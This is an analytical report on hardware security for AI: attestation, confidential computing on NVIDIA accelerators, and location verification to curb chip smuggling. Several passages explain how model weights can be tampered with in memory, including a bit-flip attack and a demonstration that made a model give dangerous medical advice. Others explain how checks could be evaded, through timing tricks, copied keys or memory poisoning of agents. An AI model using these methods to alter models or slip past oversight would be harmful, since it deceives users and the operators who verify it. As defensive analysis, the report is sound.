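Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models on protected servers, points out another limit: attestation measures a machine's state at launch, before the weights load. Its system, Modelwrap, starts with a public commitment to a particular set of weights, ties that commitment to the server, and lets the customer's software check that the server is using those weights.

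Weights can change in memory even after they load correctly. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent by flipping a single bit in an accelerator's memory. One bit can do this much damage because, in a common 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's highest bit can make a weight 65,536 times larger, and the error then spreads through the rest of the calculation. Measurements taken at startup would not reveal the change.

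The Toronto researchers used Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbors. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes how two other teams used Rowhammer on NVIDIA cards in 2026 to take over the host machine as well. Their attacks worked only with a memory protection called the IOMMU turned off, and it was off by default. These results do not transfer directly to frontier models. The cards used GDDR memory, while the accelerators in the largest AI data centers mostly use a different type, and error-correcting memory can repair many single-bit flips.

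### Checking the path and the result

Two research systems from 2026 try to extend attestation beyond startup. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), from a team mostly at NVIDIA, addresses attacks that leave a program's file intact but redirect the program while it runs. Its verifier has a map of the program's blocks of instructions and the permitted jumps between them. A tracing tool records the jumps the program makes, and the verifier looks for any that are not on the map.

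An accelerator runs thousands of threads at once, and a record of every thread would overwhelm its memory. NVIDIA's chips run threads in groups of 32, called warps, which normally carry out the same instruction at the same time, so WarpGuard can write one entry for the whole group. It also records which program the host launches on the accelerator, and from which point in the host's code. In the paper's example, an attacker swaps a robot's obstacle detector for another approved model that reports "no obstacle" most of the time. Both models are genuine, so a check of either file would find nothing wrong. WarpGuard can catch the swap because it has a list of the programs that each point in the host's code may launch.

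In the team's tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and similar devices, WarpGuard detected a known attack on accelerator programs. The team describes the slowdowns across its tests, which included eight AI workloads, as moderate. Data centers are harder to protect this way because WarpGuard trusts the operating system and the accelerator's drivers, which an intruder who controls the host may also control. WarpGuard also checks the program's path, which would usually look normal for a model with altered weights because the model does the same multiplications in the same order with different numbers.

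PAL\*M attests to properties of models and data. For example, a hospital regulator might want proof that a model reached a certain score on a medical test, without seeing the model. PAL\*M runs the test inside a protected virtual machine, hashes the model, the test and the result, and has the hardware sign them together. The developer can show the regulator this evidence later, so the regulator does not have to be present during the test. PAL\*M can also attest to training, fine-tuning, changes to a dataset and chat sessions.

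Training data posed a problem, because a large dataset may not fit in protected memory. The system has to read records from ordinary storage, where an attacker could change them, and training software reads them in random order. An ordinary hash would change with the order. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which depends only on which records it has read and how many times. A simplified version would hash each record as it arrives and add the results:

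total = h(record 1) + h(record 2) + … + h(record n)

Addition gives the same total in any order, but a swapped record changes it. (Real multiset hashes combine the values in a way that also stops an attacker from finding a different set with the same total.)

Chantasantitam and colleagues built a prototype and measured less than 11 percent overhead for common operations, low enough for a developer to consider using it. They also checked the protocol with an automated proof tool. The proof assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as described, and it doesn't cover physical attacks or leaks through side effects such as timing. PAL\*M can sign a model's score on a medical exam, but the signature doesn't show that the exam is a good test.

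### The computers around the accelerator

A server contains several smaller computers besides its processor and accelerators. The most powerful is the baseboard management controller, which carries out commands sent over the management network. It has its own processor and firmware and works even when the main processor is off. Eclypsium, which sells security checks for firmware and hardware, warned that attackers could exploit flaws in the controllers of NVIDIA's DGX servers to install a lasting backdoor. The backdoor could control all the software on the server, along with models and their training data.

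This risk is greater when servers are rented. In 2019, Eclypsium described an attack called Cloudborne, in which a malicious change to the controller's firmware survived after one customer returned a server and the cloud company rented it to another. Wiping the disks doesn't remove the change, because the firmware is stored elsewhere. A clean report from the processor and accelerator may not rule it out either, unless the controller has its own root of trust and the verifier also checks a report from it.

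Some network cards have their own processors, so they can check a server before letting it receive any passwords or keys. The blog post on hardware credentials gives the reason: "You cannot trust a host to report its own compromise." The card needs attestation too, because an intruder who controls it may be able to redirect traffic or approve a bad server.

The alternative is to limit the damage a compromised part can do. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes the data center's operator responsible for the host and its firmware updates but does not allow the operator to hold unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. Encrypted processing is supposed to enforce that rule, so a compromised management controller could switch off a server but not read the model.

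### The October 2026 demonstration

On October 29, 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of what an intruder in these lower layers could do to a model. It worked with NVIDIA on the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, describes two scenarios on an NVIDIA platform. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain who needed immediate care to stay at home. Eclypsium said such an attack could take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

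The accompanying report describes an "integrity gap" between the trusted file and the live model (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). A component with enough privileges can change the weights or instructions in memory after verification. The host machine is the easiest target, according to Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026). The report also warns that a subtle change could push a model toward writing insecure code.

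The damage in the demonstration would be harder to notice than in the Toronto result. Staff would probably take a model offline if its accuracy fell to 0.1 percent, but a model that gives bad advice on one subject could stay in service for months. However, the attack requires control of a privileged component, and the demonstration shows much more about what an intruder could do with that control than about how hard it is to get.

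NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block them. That is a fair answer for machines with the protections switched on, but the Rowhammer attacks on the host worked because one of them was off by default. A customer would therefore want evidence of how a server is configured, and attestation can provide some of it. Attestation would help less against an attacker who got in after startup. WarpGuard would probably have missed the altered weights. Software could hash the weights again every few minutes, but it would have to run somewhere the intruder could not reach, and an intruder could still avoid detection by changing the weights for one request and restoring them before the next check.

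Both companies have a commercial interest in the findings. Eclypsium's product scans AI servers, management controllers and network devices for the kind of tampering the company demonstrated. Eclypsium joined NVIDIA's program for startups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025), and its *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites the June executive order in a pitch to American defense buyers. NVIDIA had released its own security platform a month before the demonstration, according to ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026). Still, two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, and Eclypsium briefed the NSA and CISA. The basic result is unsurprising, since anyone who can write to a model's memory can change the model. The vendors' interest is a better reason to doubt claims about how common the danger is, or which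 product would remove it, than to doubt the result itself.

### From one server to thousands

Attestation can also catch some tampering before a server goes into use. Osborne reports that counterfeit chips have entered global distribution channels. On delivery, a buyer can request each component's certificate, compare the serial numbers with the maker's shipping records and compare the firmware with the maker's hashes. A counterfeit without a valid key fails the certificate check. The buyer can repeat the firmware comparison after every repair, and Eclypsium sells software that runs the comparison continuously.

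These checks have two main gaps. Many small parts on a circuit board have no key that can be used to prove what they are, and power and cooling equipment often lacks one too. And if someone put a backdoor into a chip's design before manufacture, the maker would still certify the chip as genuine. Buyers can reduce that risk by inspecting designs and factories.

Scale is the largest unsolved problem. In a passage quoted by Eclypsium, NVIDIA has described supercomputers that connect tens of thousands of its accelerators. A hypothetical cluster of 20,000 accelerators in 2,500 servers, with 30 components per server that can each produce a report, would yield 75,000 reports per round of checks. If one honest report in 10,000 fails by mistake, perhaps because of a late firmware update, the operator can expect seven or eight false alarms per round. The chance of a round with no false alarms is about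 one in 1,800. If the operator stops work at every alarm, the cluster will hardly ever run, but ignoring a few failures may mean missing the one server that an intruder controls.

The reports are also produced at slightly different times, so a machine that passed earlier may have restarted with other software before the last report arrives. Even if all 20,000 accelerators are genuine, the cluster isn't trustworthy if a compromised switch sits between them. The verifier would need proof that the machines communicate over encrypted links whose keys belong to the attested devices.

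To reduce the work, each server can check its own parts and sign a summary, and a coordinating machine can combine the 2,500 summaries. The customer then has to trust the coordinator, which becomes an attractive target for attackers. Random spot checks would make the customer less dependent on it. If 1 percent of the servers were running unapproved software, direct checks on 300 servers would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. If only one server were running it, the same checks would find it 12 percent of the time. Such checks might satisfy an inspector who wants to know whether a company is broadly running what it declared, but not a developer worried about theft, because a single server may hold a complete copy of the model.

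## Chips that show where they are

Attestation can prove that a responding chip is a genuine accelerator, but not where it is. Location matters to the US government because it has used export controls since 2022 to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces these controls, knows where an exporter said a chip was going but has no reliable way of knowing where it went next. Location verification would provide evidence of where a chip is, usually by timing how quickly it responds to a message.

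### How controlled chips reach China

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers. Researchers base such estimates on the ten or more schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, so the results depend heavily on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. The true total is twice the known one if half goes undetected, and ten times if 90 percent does.

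The way companies sell chips makes smuggling easier. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and most of these chips are made outside the United States, where American officers cannot easily intercept them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study of Chinese government records and Asian trade data, found that restricted chips likely reach China by routes that include university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Russia has used similar methods. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went there through an Indian pharmaceutical company. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws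 in His Export Control* (2025), but they can hardly do that for every server.

Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the group allegedly set up non-working copies of servers, with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A dummy server would fail a check that required it to sign a random number with a chip's secret key, even if it carried a real serial number.

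### A distance limit from the speed of light

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think tank paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed combining that signature with a clock.

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

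Call the total time t. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, whose speed c is about 300,000 km per second. The message therefore covered at most c × t on the way there and back, and the chip is at most half that far away:

distance ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is within 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km of the computer that sent the request. Light in optical fiber moves at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit falls to 1,000 km if the signal is known to have traveled through fiber. The chip is probably much closer than either limit, because the 10 milliseconds include any detours and the time the chip took to sign the reply. Each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the first limit.

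Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Apart from disputed reefs, the nearest part of China is the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China. It could still be in Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand. More landmarks narrow the area, since each one places the chip within a circle on the map and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

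Real networks make the circles much larger than necessary. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that traveled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A reply that slow shows only that the chip is within 53,400 km, which is more than the distance around the Earth, so the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

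If the test uses the speed of light in a vacuum as its limit, IAPS thought that perhaps more than half of correctly placed chips would answer too slowly to prove where they were. Landmarks closer to the data centers would help. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports placing one chip to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and another to within 298 km where the nearest usable landmark was farther away. A circle with a radius of 79 km could still contain both Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia, which are about 100 km apart.

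### How an owner could cheat

An owner who delays the reply can only make the chip look farther away. If the chip is at distance d from the landmark, the signal needs at least 2d/c for the round trip, where c is the speed of light. With an added delay x, the landmark measures at least 2d/c + x and calculates an upper limit on the distance of at least d + cx/2. Since x cannot be negative, this limit never drops below the true distance. Delaying replies from a chip in Shenzhen can keep the measurements from ruling out Antarctica, but it cannot make them show that the chip is in Singapore.

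This protection works only if the regulator treats a slow reply as proving nothing, so IAPS recommends a hard time limit. Systems that estimate the chip's exact position are easier to fool, because they calculate a longer distance from a longer delay. An owner can delay the replies to some landmarks more than others to shift the estimate in a chosen direction. In a 2010 study that IAPS cites, such delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

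Regulators may also allow for ordinary internet delays, so that fewer chips fail when their owners have reported their locations truthfully. An owner with a private fiber line, which avoids congestion and detours, could then make a chip look closer than it is. IAPS estimated that such a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a government or a large smuggling ring could afford. A private line can't defeat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but truthfully reported chips fail that limit most often.

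A copied key defeats even a check based on the vacuum limit, because the response time shows only that something able to sign with the chip's key is nearby. A relay in Singapore would normally have to forward the random number to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for its signature, adding a delay that the landmark would measure. If the relay has a copy of the key, it can sign at once while the chip works in China. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They suggest recognizing each chip by physical traits of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests. These results are promising but give little evidence of how well the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips that age and run at different temperatures.

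The simplest way to cheat is to keep chips from responding to location checks. A chip in a crate cannot respond, and a smuggler can keep a cluster off the internet. A missing response is useful evidence only if BIS knows which chips should be responding, so IAPS, like Avellar and Grunewald, wants a central registry of chips and their owners. If 2,000 chips registered to a Malaysian data center never report, investigators at least know where to go first.

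### Inspections, satellites and stricter chips

Avellar and Grunewald rated how effective several alternatives would be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) tested whether location methods are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The last two columns of the table give the two sets of judgments.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Rated effectiveness | Meets all four criteria? |
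|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | The chip calculates its position from GPS signals | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals, which may not reach chips indoors | Not rated | No |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare machines with export records | Expensive, and vulnerable to staged equipment | High | Yes |
| Video inspection | Cameras or staff show the racks to a remote auditor | AI-generated video could replace the real feed | Medium | No |
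| Random returns | The owner ships a chosen chip to a US embassy or consulate within a day or two | Swapped serial numbers and replicas | High | No |
| Timed replies | A landmark times the chip's signature | Copied keys and slow networks | High | Yes |
| Usage audits | Auditors check how much computing a cloud company supplied to each customer | Depends on honest records | Medium | Not assessed |

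Random returns have a short deadline, which is meant to leave no time to bring a chip back from China. Avellar and Grunewald think the disruption would be small, since data centers already replace faulty chips, but CSET considers mail-in checks insecure. Embassy staff could address much of that concern by switching the chip on and having it sign a random number, although they would need equipment and training.

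Timed replies appear to be more cost-effective than inspections. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost less than $1 million and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is less than 3 percent of the $450 million that the administration has requested for BIS for 2027. However, CSET warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention, and suggests using it to generate leads for inspectors.

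A more ambitious approach is to build chips that enforce rules themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor, called flexHEG, with stronger physical protection for its key. It could time the landmark's replies itself and reveal only that it was in a permitted area. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a strong enough version would make location checks unnecessary, because regulators could remotely control what the chip does wherever it is. Such a design would make smuggling much less rewarding, but it would also give someone other than the owner power over the chip, which foreign buyers fear.

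### NVIDIA's own software

NVIDIA has already built part of this system. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. Avellar and Grunewald report that its location feature estimates where a chip is from the delay in communication with NVIDIA's servers, and that it will appear first on Blackwell chips. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but declined to say whether it could prevent smuggling.

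Optional software is limited because smugglers will not install it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported on November 30 that NVIDIA planned to require location verification at neoclouds outside the United States, but gave no start date. Neoclouds are younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool covered 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have moved in two years.

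If NVIDIA runs the landmarks, it will be checking on its own customers, and it could lose a buyer by reporting that chips have disappeared. CSET recommends that an independent operator certified by BIS run them instead. It also wants one organization to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. At present, a reseller can disappear, and NVIDIA is not liable for what happened to the chips unless it knew that the reseller intended to divert them.

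### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a House version the same month, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version unanimously in March 2026.

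Supporters have since tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill would include the act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). A month later, the act was still only under consideration for the Senate's version. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The act was gaining support in early December but had not become law.

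The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Timed replies, inspections and a company's own statements about where its chips are could all qualify. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits. This is a serious weakness if Commerce chooses audits, because an owner who knows the date has time to stage equipment, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did.

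The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main trade group, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster told MIT Technology Review that representatives of NVIDIA, a member of the association, had said in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA did not put that in writing or confirm it. But NVIDIA's own software makes it hard to argue that timing a chip's replies is technically impossible. The results may still be too unreliable to justify penalties, because many chips that are where their owners say they are might fail the test.

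A second proposal in Congress does not depend on the chips themselves. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed unanimously on May 20, would create a whistleblower program (Fang, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*, 2026). A warehouse worker, for example, could report a crate of chips that no landmark can reach.

### Security, shutdown and lost sales

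Supporters do not expect location checks to stop every smuggler, but the checks would help BIS, a small agency, decide where to send its inspectors. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* adds that the bill lets companies choose a suitable method. IAPS also expects some benefit for trade, because better evidence about individual chips could reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries.

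Some security specialists fear that the checks would create new weaknesses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. The signature adds little risk, since chips with attestation already sign random numbers. The software that communicates with the landmark is a greater concern because it needs an outside connection. RAND's highest security level keeps most copies of a model's weights on networks without one, so a data center built to that standard would need a landmark on site or visits from inspectors. A registry of who owns which chips and where the chips are would also be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service.

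The dispute over remote disabling began before any such law existed. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). The regulator attributed the claims to unnamed American AI experts. NVIDIA says its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

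*The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that the act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. The clause it quotes only bars interpreting the act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which limits where a chip will work. That would stop Commerce from using the act to order a kill switch, but the quoted words do not prohibit a company from adding one or Congress from requiring one later.

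The critics are wrong to treat a timed reply as a kill switch, because signing a random number gives the landmark no control over the chip. Their political worry is more reasonable. IAPS listed disabling or slowing chips in forbidden places as possible later uses of location data, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also envisages regulators acting on a chip's location. Foreign governments that read these papers may doubt that the checks will be used only to verify location. Publishing the chip's location code and letting buyers test it would probably reassure them more than a clause in an American law.

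That doubt could cost American companies sales if buyers turn to other suppliers. The size of the loss is unknown and would depend on how good the alternatives are. Some of the lost sales would be to smugglers, which the policy is meant to prevent. A fairer concern is that an honest buyer with a slow network may face repeated questions from BIS, while a well-funded smuggler pays for a fast connection.

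### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company can use chips without smuggling them by renting computing power from a data center in Malaysia, where every chip will pass its location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made this objection in 2025, pointing out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The check relies on the timing of a chip's reply, which does not reveal who the customer is.

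The Commerce Department addressed this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including for any indirect ownership or control from countries of concern. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires new licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get these licenses. Commerce issued the rule without the usual advance notice and public comment.

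In the Nextgov article *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's former chief executive. Huang had stepped down days earlier, after press reports about his personal relationships, including one with a business associate at Megaspeed, a buyer of NVIDIA chips. CyberScoop says that, according to reports, the associate helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies and some of those chips may have gone to China. These are press reports, not the findings of a court or an investigation. Officials are unlikely to have written the 132-page rule in a few days, so the scandal probably explains its timing better than its contents.

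The rule covers Chinese customers, but American chips can also help Chinese AI companies when non-Chinese customers use them to run Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform on which to spread. A Brazilian firm that runs a Chinese open-weight model on American chips may pass both the location check and the customer check.

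Enforcement will depend on records that cloud companies keep themselves. A Chinese developer can rent computing power through a shell company, or split its work among several providers so that none appears to supply a significant amount. Usage audits could help detect split work if auditors can compare records across providers. To identify a shell company, auditors would also need to find out who pays its bills.

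## How confidential computing protects models and data

Companies commonly encrypt data in storage and in transit, but ordinary chips process it unencrypted. A cloud engineer who controls the host could therefore copy a model's weights and the data it is processing, such as a hospital's patient details, while the model runs. The usual protection is contractual, but Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) point out in *C8s* that licensing agreements and compliance certificates don't technically prevent an insider with enough privileges from reading memory.

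Confidential computing closes much of this gap. The hardware isolates and encrypts the area where the computation runs, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), so the machine's operator cannot read what is inside it.

### From encrypted weights to an encrypted answer

C8s is a design for protecting software on rented servers, from the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai. Suppose the developer in the hospital example uses it. The developer encrypts the weights, stores them with the cloud company and keeps the key in a key service of its own. A request then goes through these steps:

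1. The cloud company starts an encrypted virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host never receives, and hashes the software the machine starts with.
2. The processor and the accelerator attest to what they are and what they run. The virtual machine also creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public key in its report.
3. A broker, which runs in a TEE of its own, checks the evidence. It continues only if the hardware and startup software are approved, the application is on a signed list, and the rules for this particular key allow that application to have it.
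4. The broker forwards the request to the developer's key service, which checks the evidence again. The service encrypts the key to the weights with the virtual machine's public key and sends it back.
5. The virtual machine recovers the key, fetches the weights and decrypts them in its protected memory. It encrypts them again for the trip to the accelerator, which decrypts them in a protected part of its own memory.
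6. The hospital's software checks that the service has passed attestation, then sends the patient's details over an encrypted link that ends inside a TEE.
7. The accelerator calculates with readable numbers in its protected memory, and the letter leaves encrypted.

NVIDIA's own blueprint describes much the same key release. In C8s, the broker normally handles only an encrypted copy of the key, so a hacker who breaks into the broker cannot use it to decrypt the weights. But many cloud key services cannot encrypt a key for an outside machine. For customers who rely on one of these services, C8s has a fallback in which the broker briefly holds the unencrypted key, and a hacker inside the broker at that moment could copy it.

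The hash in the first step covers the startup software but not the application, which the virtual machine downloads later. C8s therefore puts a list of permitted applications, or the public key of the person who approves them, into the configuration that the processor hashes at startup. An intruder who edits the list changes the hash and fails the broker's check.

Nothing else is running when the broker first starts, so a person has to verify its report by hand, once for each version of the broker's software. Anthropic faces a similar problem in its own design, where the decision to trust an environment "ultimately rests on the keyserver". It is exploring ways for other parties to check the code and run independent key servers. That would help the hospital. If the developer runs the only key server and approves all the software, the hardware protects patients' details from the cloud company,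 but the hospital still has to take the developer's word about what the software does with those details.

This workflow also falls short of the draft SL5 standard, which would require weights to be decrypted only inside the accelerator. In this workflow, the virtual machine decrypts them first, so a thief could get them by breaking the protection of either the processor or the accelerator.

### What remains exposed

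The protection changes what each party can read, but everyone involved keeps some way of causing harm.

| Party | What it can no longer read | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's staff | Weights, patients' details and letters in memory | Switch the service off, or see when requests arrive and roughly how large they are |
| Other customers on the same server | The same data, even if they break into the host | Look for leaks through shared hardware, such as timing |
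| AI developer's staff | Patients' details, if the approved software keeps no readable copies | Approve new software that does keep copies |
| Hospital | Weights, even if the server stands in its own building | Query the model many times and train another on the answers |
| Chip maker | Nothing in normal operation | Certify a fake chip or sign flawed firmware |

Confidential computing does not protect availability. An operator can refuse to start the virtual machine, cut its network connection or unplug the server, and Asad and colleagues exclude all such attacks from their guarantees. An outage may be the most likely failure for the hospital.

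The approved software can also expose the data it processes. If it writes every prompt to an ordinary log, encrypting memory does not protect the logged prompts. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group, warned in its reply to the UK government's call for information that secrets may leak through logs, debugging tools and telemetry. It also acknowledged that isolation does not help when an attacker plants malicious instructions in an AI agent's long-term memory, since the agent reads them as part of its normal work.

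A flaw in the approved software could be worse than a careless log, because that software is allowed to read the decrypted weights. Anthropic says it may limit how fast data can leave servers that hold the weights, or require approval from a safety classifier (a model that screens requests) before the main model can run. Encryption would not stop a thief who had taken over the software inside the TEE, but the limits on data transfer would slow the theft.

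Physical tampering is the other large exception. C8s assumes that whoever houses the server will not probe its memory or replace its parts, although the host is often the same company whose administrators the design treats as untrusted. Attacks such as TEE.fail, which researchers disclosed in 2025, make this assumption risky.

### What researchers found in NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA sells the best-known accelerators with this protection but has published few details of how they work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the design. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, intercepted messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100 accelerator and compared them with NVIDIA's patents.

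The threat model assumes that an attacker may control the host's operating system and startup firmware, read and alter traffic between the processor and the accelerator, install different firmware on the accelerator, or remove the accelerator from the server. It excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside.

The H100 reserves most of its memory as a protected region and puts a firewall between that region and the host. The H100 also cannot directly read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory that both can access. The sender encrypts the data before writing it to the buffer, and the receiver decrypts it on its own side. At startup, the two establish one master secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Counters make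 old messages invalid, so an attacker cannot record and replay them.

To test the firewall, the team read all 4.2 million addresses through which a host can normally reach the accelerator's control registers. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them readable is harmless.

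The team also examined six paths that data take between the virtual machine and the accelerator, and found leaks in several. On the command path, the chip and driver encrypt the commands but not the data used to track them, so a hostile host can follow their progress. The host might also be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the pointers that mark the next one. Large memory transfers take measurably longer than small ones, which reveals something about their size. The signals confirming that the accelerator has wiped a piece of memory are also unprotected, so a host could tamper with them.

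None of these leaks exposed a model's weights or a user's prompt. However, weights and prompts travel through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, and the team had to mark the security of that path as unknown. The results are therefore reassuring about the parts outsiders can inspect, but they provide little evidence about the part that matters most to a model's owner. This is a good reason for the UK program to include *verifiable* confidential computing among its research areas.

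Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publication. They tested one accelerator at a time. On the H100, the links between accelerators carry unencrypted data even in the mode that combines several of them. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links, but like the H100 it still used staging buffers in early 2026.

### What the protection costs

Companies are unlikely to use confidential computing if it makes their models much slower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators by running each workload once with the protection on and once with it off. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in finding a small slowdown. They did not test whether the protection is secure.

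| Workload | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one accelerator, with adapted software | Under 1% of throughput |
| Answering requests with a large model on four accelerators | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight accelerators | About 3% |
| The same eight accelerators, but with short answers | About 14% |
| Answering requests on one accelerator, with standard software | 34 to 39% |
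| Training on eight accelerators | Usually 10 to 13% more time |

A throughput loss near the top of the 1 to 39 percent range would add far more to a budget than one near the bottom. A company that needs the output of 1,000 unprotected servers would have to add about 31 servers if protection reduced throughput by 3 percent, but about 540 if it reduced throughput by 35 percent.

Confidential computing hardly slows the arithmetic, and most of the slowdown comes from sending commands and data across encrypted links. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token requires many small calculations, which the host submits to the accelerator as separate commands. With confidential computing on, each command has to cross an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds (µs).

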